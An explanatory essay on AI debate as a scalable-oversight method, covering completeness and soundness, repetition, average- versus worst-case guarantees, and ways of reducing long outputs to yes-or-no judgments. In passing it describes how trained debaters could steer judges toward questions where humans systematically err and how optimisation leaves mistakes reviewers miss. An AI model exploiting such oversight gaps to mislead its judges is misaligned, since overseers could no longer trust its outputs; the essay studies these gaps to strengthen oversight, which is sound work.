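# Reducing open-ended AI outputs to yes-or-no judgments to recover debate guarantees

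## What a debate guarantee says about a yes-or-no question

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over whether a claim is true, and a weaker party, usually a person, reads the argument and picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and complexity theorists have since proved a series of theorems about when the honest side wins. The theorems concern questions with exactly two possible answers, but much of what people ask AI systems for is longer, such as reports, proofs and programs. How far the theorems apply to these outputs depends on how someone reduces them to yes-or-no judgments and on what those judgments leave out.

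Human judges might need help evaluating an AI system's work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in an AI system when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer could read the whole contract, but paying for that on every training example would be far too expensive.

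In a debate, one AI makes a claim and the other disputes it. Theory papers often call them Alice and Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice has written a large change to a codebase. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob picks out one library call, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library the production system runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

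The other scheme, an interactive proof, drops Bob. A single powerful AI, the prover, tries to convince a weak judge (called a verifier in the theory papers), who questions it and checks some of its replies. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prefer this scheme because debate needs two equally able, properly motivated AIs, one of them truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on all of these conditions. Their scheme also needs assumptions. One version works only if a small fraction of wrong human judgments along the way would not change the final answer, which lets the judge rely on spot checks. Another requires the source of the judgments to have a particular algebraic structure.

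### Completeness and soundness

Complexity theorists call a yes-or-no question a decision problem and write it as a set L of strings, where a string x belongs to L exactly when the answer for x is yes. For the question "Is this number prime?", L is the set of strings that represent prime numbers.

The mathematics represents the human as a human-judgment oracle, which takes one small question, such as "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?", and returns 0 or 1. The algorithms can submit questions and read the answers, but they cannot see how the oracle reaches them. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that when a debater consults the oracle during training, it is predicting what a person would answer. When the judge consults it, a human rater has to do some work, so the goal is to keep the judge's queries few. The simplest oracle always gives the same answer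 to the same question. A more realistic one answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question, since raters disagree.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that earlier analyses treat the human judgments as defining what is correct. In those theorems, a "true" claim is one that the agreed procedure would accept if run in full, with every human question put to the oracle. If the humans are wrong, the theorems still hold, but "true" no longer has its intended meaning.

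Two numbers then describe how good a protocol is. Completeness, c, is the guaranteed chance that the judge accepts a true claim when Alice defends it honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness, s, is the largest chance that the judge accepts a false claim when Bob plays honestly, whatever Alice does. A good protocol has a high c and a low s. The protocol in the 2023 paper's main theorem has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. An honest Alice therefore gets a true claim accepted at least 60% of the time, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power, and no strategy lets her get a false claim accepted more than 40% of the time against an honest Bob.

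That guarantee describes how the judge treats a given claim. It does not mean that 60% of accepted claims are true. Suppose only one claim in ten is true and the protocol performs exactly at its limits. Out of 100 claims, the judge accepts 6 true ones and 36 false ones. An accepted claim is then true only one time in seven, so a single run of a 3/5–2/5 protocol is close to useless as a filter.

A debate guarantee is worth proving even if it beats a coin toss only slightly, because a dependable margin is information and repetition can magnify it. A judge who ignores the debate and tosses a coin accepts true claims half the time and false claims half the time, which gives completeness 1/2 and soundness 1/2. The definition in the 2023 paper therefore requires completeness c to be strictly above 1/2 and soundness s to be strictly below it. A judge who erred in 60% of runs on every question would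 also be informative, since a yes-or-no question has only one other answer and reversing the verdicts would make them right in 60% of runs.

### What repetition can and cannot fix

Run the debate k times on the same claim and go with the majority. If each run gives the right verdict with probability 0.6, the majority of three runs is right with probability 0.648, which isn't much of an improvement. But the gain compounds. Write the chance of a correct verdict as 1/2 + m, where m is the margin. For the majority to be wrong, the share of correct runs has to fall at least m below its expected value, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance of that over k independent runs to

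exp(−2km²).

The bound is loose for a handful of runs and becomes useful as k grows. Solving it for k gives the number of runs that suffice:

| Margin m | Runs for error below 1% | Runs for error below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 231 | 691 |
| 0.05 | 922 | 2,764 |
| 0.01 | 23,026 | 69,078 |

Cutting the chance of error from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of runs needed, whereas halving the margin quadruples it. This is why theorists want a margin that does not shrink as the problem grows. If the margin on a 10,000-word contract were one in 10,000, then by the same formula, getting the chance of error below 1% would take about 230 million runs.

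Learning from earlier runs does not help a dishonest Alice if the runs take place one after another, because the soundness limit applies to each new run whatever she does in it.

When an honest prover always passes, the judge can reject on the first failure and doesn't need a majority. In the classical interactive proofs that Chen and colleagues build on, σ parallel repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−σ, so twenty of them bring it to about one in a million. In the model that Zhang and colleagues study, however, a human carries out the checks and sometimes makes a mistake, so each extra check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. With a 98% chance of passing each check, a true claim survives twenty of them only about 67% of the time.

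All of this deals with random error. Suppose instead that one question misleads people, so that 60% of raters get it wrong. Repetition then makes the error more likely. By the same formula, the majority after 231 runs is wrong with probability above 99%. A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the same distinction. A procedure can correct for noise by sampling the human more often, but if the human is systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions.

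There are reasons to expect systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can produce them in oversight protocols. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds a selection effect, in which optimisation pressure during training leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the errors a judge encounters will not be a random sample of possible errors, and asking more raters of the same kind will help less than the formula suggests. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem the case of a judge who is wrong on some subset of queries.

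Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in training than their number suggests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must infer the judge's standards from verdicts. It gives cases where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but where k corrupted verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows like d times k. Its more basic objection is that proving honest Alice has a winning strategy does not show that training will find it.

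### Every question, or most questions

A worst-case guarantee holds for every question, including one picked by an adversary, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over some distribution of questions and can fail completely on a few of them.

An example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates a worst-case guarantee. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, meaning that it satisfies J requirements about speakers and rooms. She picks one requirement uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, she finds one with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak, but it covers every bad schedule, even one designed by someone who knows her method. The probability comes from her random choice and doesn't depend on how often particular schedules occur.

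Suppose an organiser always checks every requirement except the room for the closing talk. If conflicts over that room are rare, she is right about nearly all schedules, and her average is far better than that of the colleague who makes one random check. But she approves any schedule whose only conflict is over that room, however many times she repeats her review.

The debate literature contains both average-case and worst-case guarantees. For prover-estimator debate, the protocol of the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions Alice answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions from the training distribution, or over 95% when ε is 1%. The theorem does not identify which questions she may get wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems. They grant that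 the average-case result is enough to make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Whether the average-case guarantee is good enough depends on who picks the questions after training and what happens when an answer is wrong.

Assumptions about the human have the same weakness. The UK AISI post discusses the assumption that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions, and notes that this fraction has to be defined over some distribution of questions. People may do well on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. They could steer the debate towards strange questions that are rare in the normal distribution but account for most human errors.

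### Who needs to know whose strategy

The theorems also differ in what they require of honest Bob. Suppose Alice hands in a report in two halves with one false figure, and Bob wins if he finds it. If he has time to check both halves, he should, whatever Alice has done. This is a dominant strategy, meaning that no alternative does better against any opponent.

Now suppose Bob has time to check only one half. Neither choice is always best, because checking the first half finds errors Alice puts early but misses those she puts late. Bob does have a good reply if Alice must commit to a strategy first and he can study it before he chooses. This is a Stackelberg game, with Alice as leader and Bob as follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob plays his best reply to whatever strategy Alice commits to, and Alice commits to the strategy that serves her best given those replies. Here she would choose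 which half gets the error by coin toss, and Bob would find it half the time.

With a dominant strategy, one Bob does well against every Alice, whereas in the Stackelberg case each Alice has some Bob who does well against her, possibly a different one each time. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol has the dominant-strategy guarantee. Prover-estimator debate has the Stackelberg guarantee, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct their honest Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires Alice to be fixed first. A Bob built to match one version of Alice therefore has no guarantee against the next version. Li and colleagues say that training towards dominant strategies is also much more stable and tractable in practice, but they offer no experiment to support this.

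### One bit

Every guarantee so far concerns a single yes-or-no answer. In prover-estimator debate, Alice first states a one-bit answer to the question, and the rest of the debate tests it. Chen and colleagues have their prover show that a computation outputs 1. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues covered longer answers in one sentence, by appealing to a classical technique for recovering a long answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

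*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a protocol reaches the right yes-or-no verdict on a claim and every report in it is locally accurate, the protocol may not control what other information the transcript conveys to the person reading it.

The contract from the 2023 paper might run to thousands of words, but a debate about it returns only a yes or a no. The theorems apply only after somebody has chosen a yes-or-no question to debate, such as "Is this contract acceptable?" or "Does clause 14 contradict clause 3?"

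## What is lost when the answer is long

A coin toss answers any yes-or-no question correctly half the time, even if an adversary picked the question. The guarantee is weaker for longer outputs because there are more possibilities. Suppose an adversary decides which one of N possible outputs is acceptable, and an AI has to produce it without any other information. Picking uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/N whatever the adversary decided, and no strategy guarantees more. The AI's probabilities for the N outputs add up to 1, so at least one output has probability 1/N or less, and an adversary who knows the strategy can make that output the acceptable one.

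The guarantee is 50% for N = 2 and 10% for N = 10. A 1,000-bit output has 2^1000 possible values, so the guarantee drops to 2^−1000, or about one in 10^301. At eight bits per character, 1,000 bits is only 125 characters, roughly one sentence. If K of the outputs are acceptable, the guarantee rises to K/N, which doesn't help much when nearly every string of characters is gibberish.

A wrong answer is also less informative than a wrong yes-or-no verdict, since ruling out one 1,000-bit output leaves 2^1000 − 1 others.

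The 2^−1000 probability is the baseline that replaces the coin toss, not a forecast of how capable AI systems will perform, since they don't guess blindly. Beating this baseline means very little. An AI that produced the one acceptable 1,000-bit output in 1% of attempts would do about 10^299 times better than chance and would still fail 99 times in 100.

### Small errors add up

If an AI gets each bit of a 1,000-bit output right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that it gets every bit right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If its mistakes were not independent and all fell in the same 1% of attempts, 99% of its outputs would be perfect.

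The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that 99% accuracy might count as solving a typical benchmark, but a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps.

Repetition can fix this, but voting on each bit takes far fewer attempts than voting on whole outputs. People would need tens of thousands of attempts to see the correct whole output even a few times. Taking the majority of three attempts per bit raises the chance of a perfect 1,000-bit output from 0.00004 to about 0.74, and taking the majority of five raises it to 0.99.

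Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. For each move, they sampled a language model until one candidate led every other by a set number of votes. They also threw away badly formatted responses because they believed formatting mistakes were a sign of faulty reasoning. They report a run of over a million steps with no errors. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because, unlike a research report, it comes already divided into steps. The method also needs the right move to be at least as likely as any wrong one, so voting can't correct a model's systematic errors.

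### Learning among 2^1000 choices

Both calculations take the AI's skill as given, but debaters have to acquire it by playing many rounds. Theorists study this learning as a repeated game. In each of T rounds, a player picks one of N actions (here, outputs) and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. The player's regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight, minus the total the player received. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both players' regret per round goes to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching strategies.

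The standard method is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. Every action starts with the same weight. After each round the player multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηg), where g is the payoff that the action earned or would have earned, and η sets the speed of learning. The player then picks the next action with probability proportional to its weight. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, give the known bound on its regret,

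√(T ln N / 2),

and show that no smaller constant would do for Hedge. Dividing by T, average regret falls to 0.1 once T reaches 50 ln N. With two actions that takes 35 rounds. With 2^1000 actions it takes about 35,000. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a looser constant, which would make it 139,000, but the growth with ln N is the same.

By this count, a 1,000-bit output requires only a thousand times as many rounds as a single bit. But after each round, Hedge needs the payoff of every action, including those the player didn't choose, and nobody can grade 2^1000 outputs or store a weight for each. Hazan and Koren (2015) note in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that Hedge's computation grows linearly with N, even though its regret guarantee depends on N only through its logarithm.

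If the judge grades only the output the AI produced, the number of rounds depends on N itself. Suppose one output, chosen at random, scores 1 and all the others score 0. Each round tests a single output, so T rounds find the good one with probability at most T/N. For 35,000 rounds and 2^1000 outputs, that is about 3 × 10^−297. Hazan and Koren mention a similar result about games, which they call folklore, that an algorithm needs time proportional to N to approximate an equilibrium if it can only look up payoffs one at a time.

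This argument assumes that the payoffs have no structure. Real grades do have some, since correcting one typo in a report hardly changes its grade. Hazan and Koren list several kinds of structure, such as linear or convex payoffs, that typically reduce the running time to a power of ln N. Training must also exploit some structure, or language models would never learn from graded outputs. But none of this shows that the payoffs in a debate have the structure the theorems need.

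*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the searching to the AI instead. It models the AI as an optimization oracle, which takes the opponent's past play and returns the action that would have done best against it. Hazan and Koren had proved that even with such an oracle, the total running time must grow like √N, which is 2^500 for a 1,000-bit output. Chen and colleagues therefore assume a stronger "smooth" oracle, which adds a random bonus to every action's payoff before picking the best. The randomness helps because an opponent can exploit a player who predictably repeats whatever has worked best so far.

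With one call to the smooth oracle per round, expected regret grows like √(T ln N), as with Hedge. A more elaborate algorithm achieves the same rate for internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by always replacing one particular action with another. Its computation per round grows as a power of T, not of N.

The result depends mostly on the oracle assumption. Chen and colleagues count each oracle call as one unit of time, although each call finds the best of 2^1000 outputs, every one with its own random bonus. A language model that suggests a good reply is at best a rough approximation of this oracle. In their experiment, they imitated the noise by perturbing the judge's scores before the debaters saw them and by sampling the debaters' words at random. On 100 reading-comprehension questions, the two methods together raised the share of correct verdicts compared with debates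 without noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed). But the debaters argued for two answers fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test choosing among long outputs. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on this work, Hazan (2023) called the algorithm itself "not yet practical".

Even a perfect oracle would only ensure that the debater does nearly as well as the best fixed action, as measured by the judge's verdicts. Whether those verdicts favour acceptable outputs depends on the question the judge answers. The four main options are to settle the output bit by bit, ask whether a finished output is acceptable, ask which of two outputs is better, or check a list of criteria.

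### Bit by bit

Recovering a long answer from yes-or-no questions is an old technique in complexity theory. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) uses the example of factoring. If 91 isn't prime, its smallest factor above 1 lies between 2 and 9. We first ask whether 91 has a factor between 2 and 5, and the answer is no. We then ask whether it has one between 6 and 7, and the answer is yes. Finally, we ask whether 6 is a factor. It isn't, so the smallest factor is 7. Three questions are enough for eight candidates, and 1,000 are enough for 2^1000.

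The general procedure builds the output one bit at a time, from left to right. We first ask whether any acceptable output exists. If one does, we ask whether an acceptable output starts with 0, and write down 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. We then ask whether one starts with the bits written so far followed by 0, choose the next bit the same way, and repeat until the output is complete. If every answer is right, the finished output is acceptable.

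This works well when fixing a bit leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, a property called self-reducibility. The classic case is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true or false to its variables. Setting the first variable to true gives one shorter formula, and setting it to false gives another. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these is. *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (2019) traces the idea to work by Schnorr and by Meyer and Paterson in the 1970s.

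If a debate protocol handles each of these questions, its guarantee extends to the whole output, but each question needs many runs. Suppose each run gives the right verdict with probability 3/5. The chance that at least one of 1,000 bits is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of error, so keeping the total at or below 1% allows each bit an error probability of 0.00001. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over ln(100,000)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 576, independent runs per bit is enough.

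| Length in bits | Chance all are right with one run each | Runs per bit for total error below 1% | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 231 | 231 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 346 | 3,460 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^−23 | 461 | 46,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10^−222 | 576 | 576,000 |

The number of runs per bit grows slowly, so the total number of runs depends mostly on the number of bits. Stopping early reduces the runs per bit. Under the voting rule of Meyerson and colleagues, one would repeat the debate on a bit until one verdict leads by 29. By their formula, this also keeps the error per bit below 0.00001, and it takes about 145 runs on average. Part of the reduction is only apparent, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates how many runs a fixed-size vote needs.

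The choice of each bit has to depend on the bits already chosen. Suppose one part of a program sends a distance and another reads it, and each part has a bit that sets its unit, 0 for metres and 1 for feet. The outputs 00 and 11 are acceptable, while 01 and 10 are not. If two separate debates settle the bits, one can conclude that the first part may use metres, because 00 is acceptable, and the other that the second part may use feet, because 11 is acceptable. Both verdicts are correct, but together they give 01, a broken program. The left-to-right procedure avoids this by fixing the earlier bits. Once the first bit is 0, the next question is whether an acceptable output starts with 00. One does, so the second bit is also 0.

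If only one output were acceptable, people could settle its bits separately and in parallel. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes a technique of Valiant and Vazirani that adds random conditions strict enough to have a reasonable chance of ruling out all but one acceptable output. In the example, requiring the second bit to be 0 leaves only 00.

Bit-by-bit questions are also strange to ask a human. Asking whether any acceptable 1,000-bit output starts with 0 means asking about 2^999 outputs at once. If the answer is yes, Alice can show an example, but if it is no, an honest debater has to defend the claim that all of them are unacceptable.

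The left-to-right procedure also needs correct answers to the particular questions it generates, so an average-case guarantee may be useless. *Average-Case Complexity* describes a decision method that answers nearly every question correctly but fails on those close to the desired output. Each search soon reaches those questions, so it recovers only the first few bits. The version with random extra conditions works on average, but only if the method fails on less than 1/m² of questions, where m is the length of the output in bits. For 1,000 bits, that is one question in a million. At ε = 1%, the guarantee for prover-estimator debate covers a little over 95% of questions, far fewer than this requires.

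Some yes-or-no questions don't lead to the output at all. A computer can quickly tell that a large number isn't prime without finding a factor. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) proves, under an unproven assumption in complexity theory, that for some ways of manipulating elections, an efficient method for telling whether a manipulation is possible does not yield an efficient method for finding one. The factoring procedure avoids this problem by asking whether the number has a factor within a given range, which is more informative than asking whether it is prime.

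### Is this output acceptable?

The AI can instead write the whole output first. Alice claims that it is acceptable, Bob disputes this, and a single yes-or-no debate settles the question. Without Bob, this resembles NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) draw this comparison in *AI safety via debate*. In their comparison, the AI finds a solution the human couldn't have found, and the human only has to recognise that it is good.

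The number of debates no longer depends on the length of the output. If each debate is right 3/5 of the time, 231 debates bring the error below 1% for a sentence or a book, provided the protocol's guarantee covers the question "Is this book acceptable?"

However, the guarantee applies only to the verdict. If the AI always submits gibberish and the judge always rejects it, every verdict is correct but no report is ever accepted. One remedy is to sample outputs until one passes, but this requires a much more accurate judge. If the AI writes a perfect 1,000-bit output once in 23,000 attempts, a judge with a 1% error rate would accept more than 230 bad outputs for every good one. For 99% of accepted outputs to be good, the judge could accept only about one bad output in 2.3 million. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes 733 runs per attempt, or about 17 million runs for each good output, compared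 with 576,000 for settling the bits in order.

A single verdict is also a poor training signal. A blank page and a careful report with one wrong figure both get a no, so when all of an AI's outputs fail, the verdicts give it no information about which came closer.

### Is this one better than that one?

An AI can learn from comparisons even when both outputs are poor. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob each propose a holiday destination, and the judge compares those two without having to consider the full list. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations and both debaters play perfectly, Alice has to open with the best one, because Bob would beat any other by naming a better one.

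Repetition also helps here when the judge is imperfect. In a knockout tournament of 1,024 candidate outputs, the best output has to win ten matches in a row. If the judge is right 3/5 of the time and each match is run once, the probability of that is 0.6%. With 346 runs per match, it rises to at least 99%, and the whole tournament takes about 354,000 runs.

All of this assumes there is a best output. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Bob can name an output that beats whichever of the three Alice proposes, so we learn nothing from her loss about the quality of her proposal. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this sort of inconsistency occurs in language model judges. They had the judge compare three models' responses to the same instruction in pairs, showing each pair in both orders to offset position bias.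 GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models were compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21% to 23%.

Both judges are now old, and GPT-4-Turbo's lower rates suggest that stronger judges are more consistent. But GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were similar in quality, as two debaters trained against each other probably will be. Rewording the judge's instructions may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from earlier attempts with six prompt templates as limited.

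Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other. This raised the correlation between their ranking and Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 95.0% to 96.4%. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the models. That is reassuring for ranking models, but it doesn't help with a debate about a single question, where there is nothing to average over.

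Winning a comparison also doesn't make an output acceptable. If Alice and Bob both hand in contracts that a court would throw out, the judge will still prefer one of them.

### A list of criteria

Someone can also list the criteria an acceptable output must meet and ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question about each. If every criterion must hold, errors add up as they do for bits, but there are far fewer criteria than bits. With twenty criteria and 3/5 reliability, keeping the total error below 1% takes 381 runs per criterion, or 7,620 in all, whether the output is a page or a book. Under this rule, a single wrong verdict can cause a good output to be rejected. Rules that add up weighted scores may be less fragile. Li and colleagues measure this kind of fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity.

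The guarantee covers only the criteria on the list. That is enough for the conference schedule of Zhang and colleagues, because the list defines what counts as an acceptable schedule. People who write such lists for research reports, usually called rubrics, have no comparable definition to work from. A report can meet a rubric's requirements to define its terms, cite its sources and state its uncertainties, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

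Criteria can also miss how the parts of an output fit together. Suppose the list for the two-part program requires the first part to send the distance in a standard unit and the second part to read it in a standard unit. The broken program 01 passes both criteria. A third criterion requiring the two units to match would catch the fault, but somebody has to think of it before the judge starts grading.

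## The 2018 debate proposal and its treatment of large answers

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about yes-or-no questions in their 2018 paper. They also suggested, in a single paragraph, how debate might handle answers too long for anyone to read, but the theorem doesn't cover that suggestion.

### The rules of the game

Two AIs receive the same question. Each states an answer, and both may state the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one AI gains the other loses.

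The AIs play this game many times during training. After training, no debate is necessary, and the AI gives its opening answer. The statements matter because they determine which opening answers win, and so which ones the AI learns to give.

The approach depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say people would have to test this claim in each setting. Nobody assigns the AIs a side, so if the claim holds, both should do best by telling the truth. A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, so the two sides follow a single line of argument, which keeps debates short.

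### What the theorem says

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, though the running time can grow exponentially. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

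In the proof, a program H replaces the human judge. It reads the debate and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can force a win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) = 1.

If some x makes H return 1 for every reply y, Alice wins by playing it. Otherwise, every x has a reply that makes H return 0, and Bob wins by playing that reply. For example, suppose x and y are single bits. If H returns 1 only when they are equal, Bob wins by choosing the opposite of Alice's bit. If H returns 1 when at least one of the bits is 1, Alice wins by choosing 1.

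Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. By a standard theorem in complexity theory, any PSPACE question is equivalent to an alternating formula of this kind with only polynomially many alternations. Optimal debaters then settle whether the formula is true by taking turns choosing values for its variables.

A short debate can check an exponentially long computation by repeatedly halving it. Alice claims that a program ends by printing "yes", and she states what its memory contained halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation doesn't go as she says. Bob picks that half, Alice states the memory contents at its midpoint, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which H can check. A program whose entire state fits in 1,000 bits can run for at most 2^1000 steps before it repeats a state, so about 1,000 halvings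 are enough.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To state the true midpoint of a 2^1000-step computation, Alice may have to run half of it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, as well as their assumption that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later made the debaters' workload their main objection to the 2018 theory, and their own protocols require much less work from the honest debater.

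The theorem also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a company training an AI has to use the people it can hire. Irving and colleagues suggest that once judges are good enough, only the AI's ability limits debate, but they don't know whether people are that good. They also acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement of the paper that they had no theoretical guarantee that training would lead to optimal play, and pointed to the success of self-play in games such as Go.

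### Counting primes

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^n. For n = 100, the answer is about 94 bits long, but a single debate can test it.

Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes below 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. She then splits her count for that half in the same way.

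| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two counts must add to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong. If her total is right, she can give the true count for both halves at every split, and Bob has no wrong count to pick.

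A debate over the number of primes below 2^100 takes 100 splits. The judge checks the addition at each split and tests whether a single number is prime at the end. Recovering the answer bit by bit would take 94 separate debates, but one is enough here because only one count is correct. Alice opens with a count, and the debate settles the yes-or-no question of whether there are exactly that many primes below 2^100. Her best opening is the true count, since every false one loses.

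The debaters do far more computation than the judge. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^15 for n = 100 and about 3 × 10^150 for n = 1,000. The judge only has to follow 100 splits in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Both cases count as solved under the theorem, even though the second count is far beyond any computer.

Halving also stops working when more than one answer is possible. Suppose Alice has to simulate 1,000 coin tosses, and she reports 1,000 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false step, but the whole sequence has a probability of 2^−1000. Irving and colleagues note that including the random numbers in the question would make the result unique again, but they doubt that a real AI could learn to play the resulting game. They left this problem open, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues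 took it up in 2023.

The example also depends on addition. A count for the whole range is wrong only if the count for one of the halves is wrong. Many outputs, such as the program that mixes metres and feet, don't have this property, because the whole can be wrong even when each part is fine by itself.

### Choosing a holiday

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate the open-ended question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge shouldn't stop as soon as they feel sure, because they might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of Alaska after Alice's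 objection.

The verdict compares only Alaska with Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose even if Hawaii is better than both, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. She can learn from the loss and open with Hawaii next time.

With perfect play, Alice would have to open with the best destination, but a real Bob can only name the best alternative he can find. If neither debater thinks of the best destination, Alice can win with a worse one, and the transcript won't reveal that a better one exists. In the prime-counting debate, however, Bob can defeat a wrong count without offering a better answer.

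*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes this limit explicit in a mathematical model. The two debaters choose their answers at the start, and the debate returns the answer of whichever debater scores higher. Kovařík and Carey define the error of a debate as the distance between that answer and the truth. For a question about where to eat, the distance could be the diner's disappointment. If both debaters suggest bad restaurants, the error is large even when the judge correctly picks the better one. Under their definition, whether a debate is truth-promoting therefore depends on which answers the debaters choose to defend, as well as on whether the judge picks the right winner.

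### Answers too long to read

Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Each debater would choose a complete summary before the debate starts. The judge wouldn't read either summary in full. The debaters would argue about the summaries and reveal short passages as evidence.

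Suppose page 62 of Alice's summary says that a study found an effect of 3%, when the study found 0.3%. Bob can reveal that sentence and the debate can focus on what the study found, so the judge reads a few lines instead of 200 pages. If Alice hadn't committed to her summary beforehand, she could rewrite page 62 as soon as Bob objected. The passages also have to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

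"AI safety via debate" suggests that hiding most of the text might also protect the judge. If Bob's document would have bad consequences, Alice could warn the judge during the debate while most of the text stayed hidden.

The paper gives no rule for turning the revealed passages into a verdict and proves nothing about the method. The method would probably work well when the summary contains a false sentence. It could also catch some omissions. If Bob claims that the summary never discusses inequality, Alice can refute him by revealing one passage that does, and if she reveals nothing, the judge has good reason to believe him.

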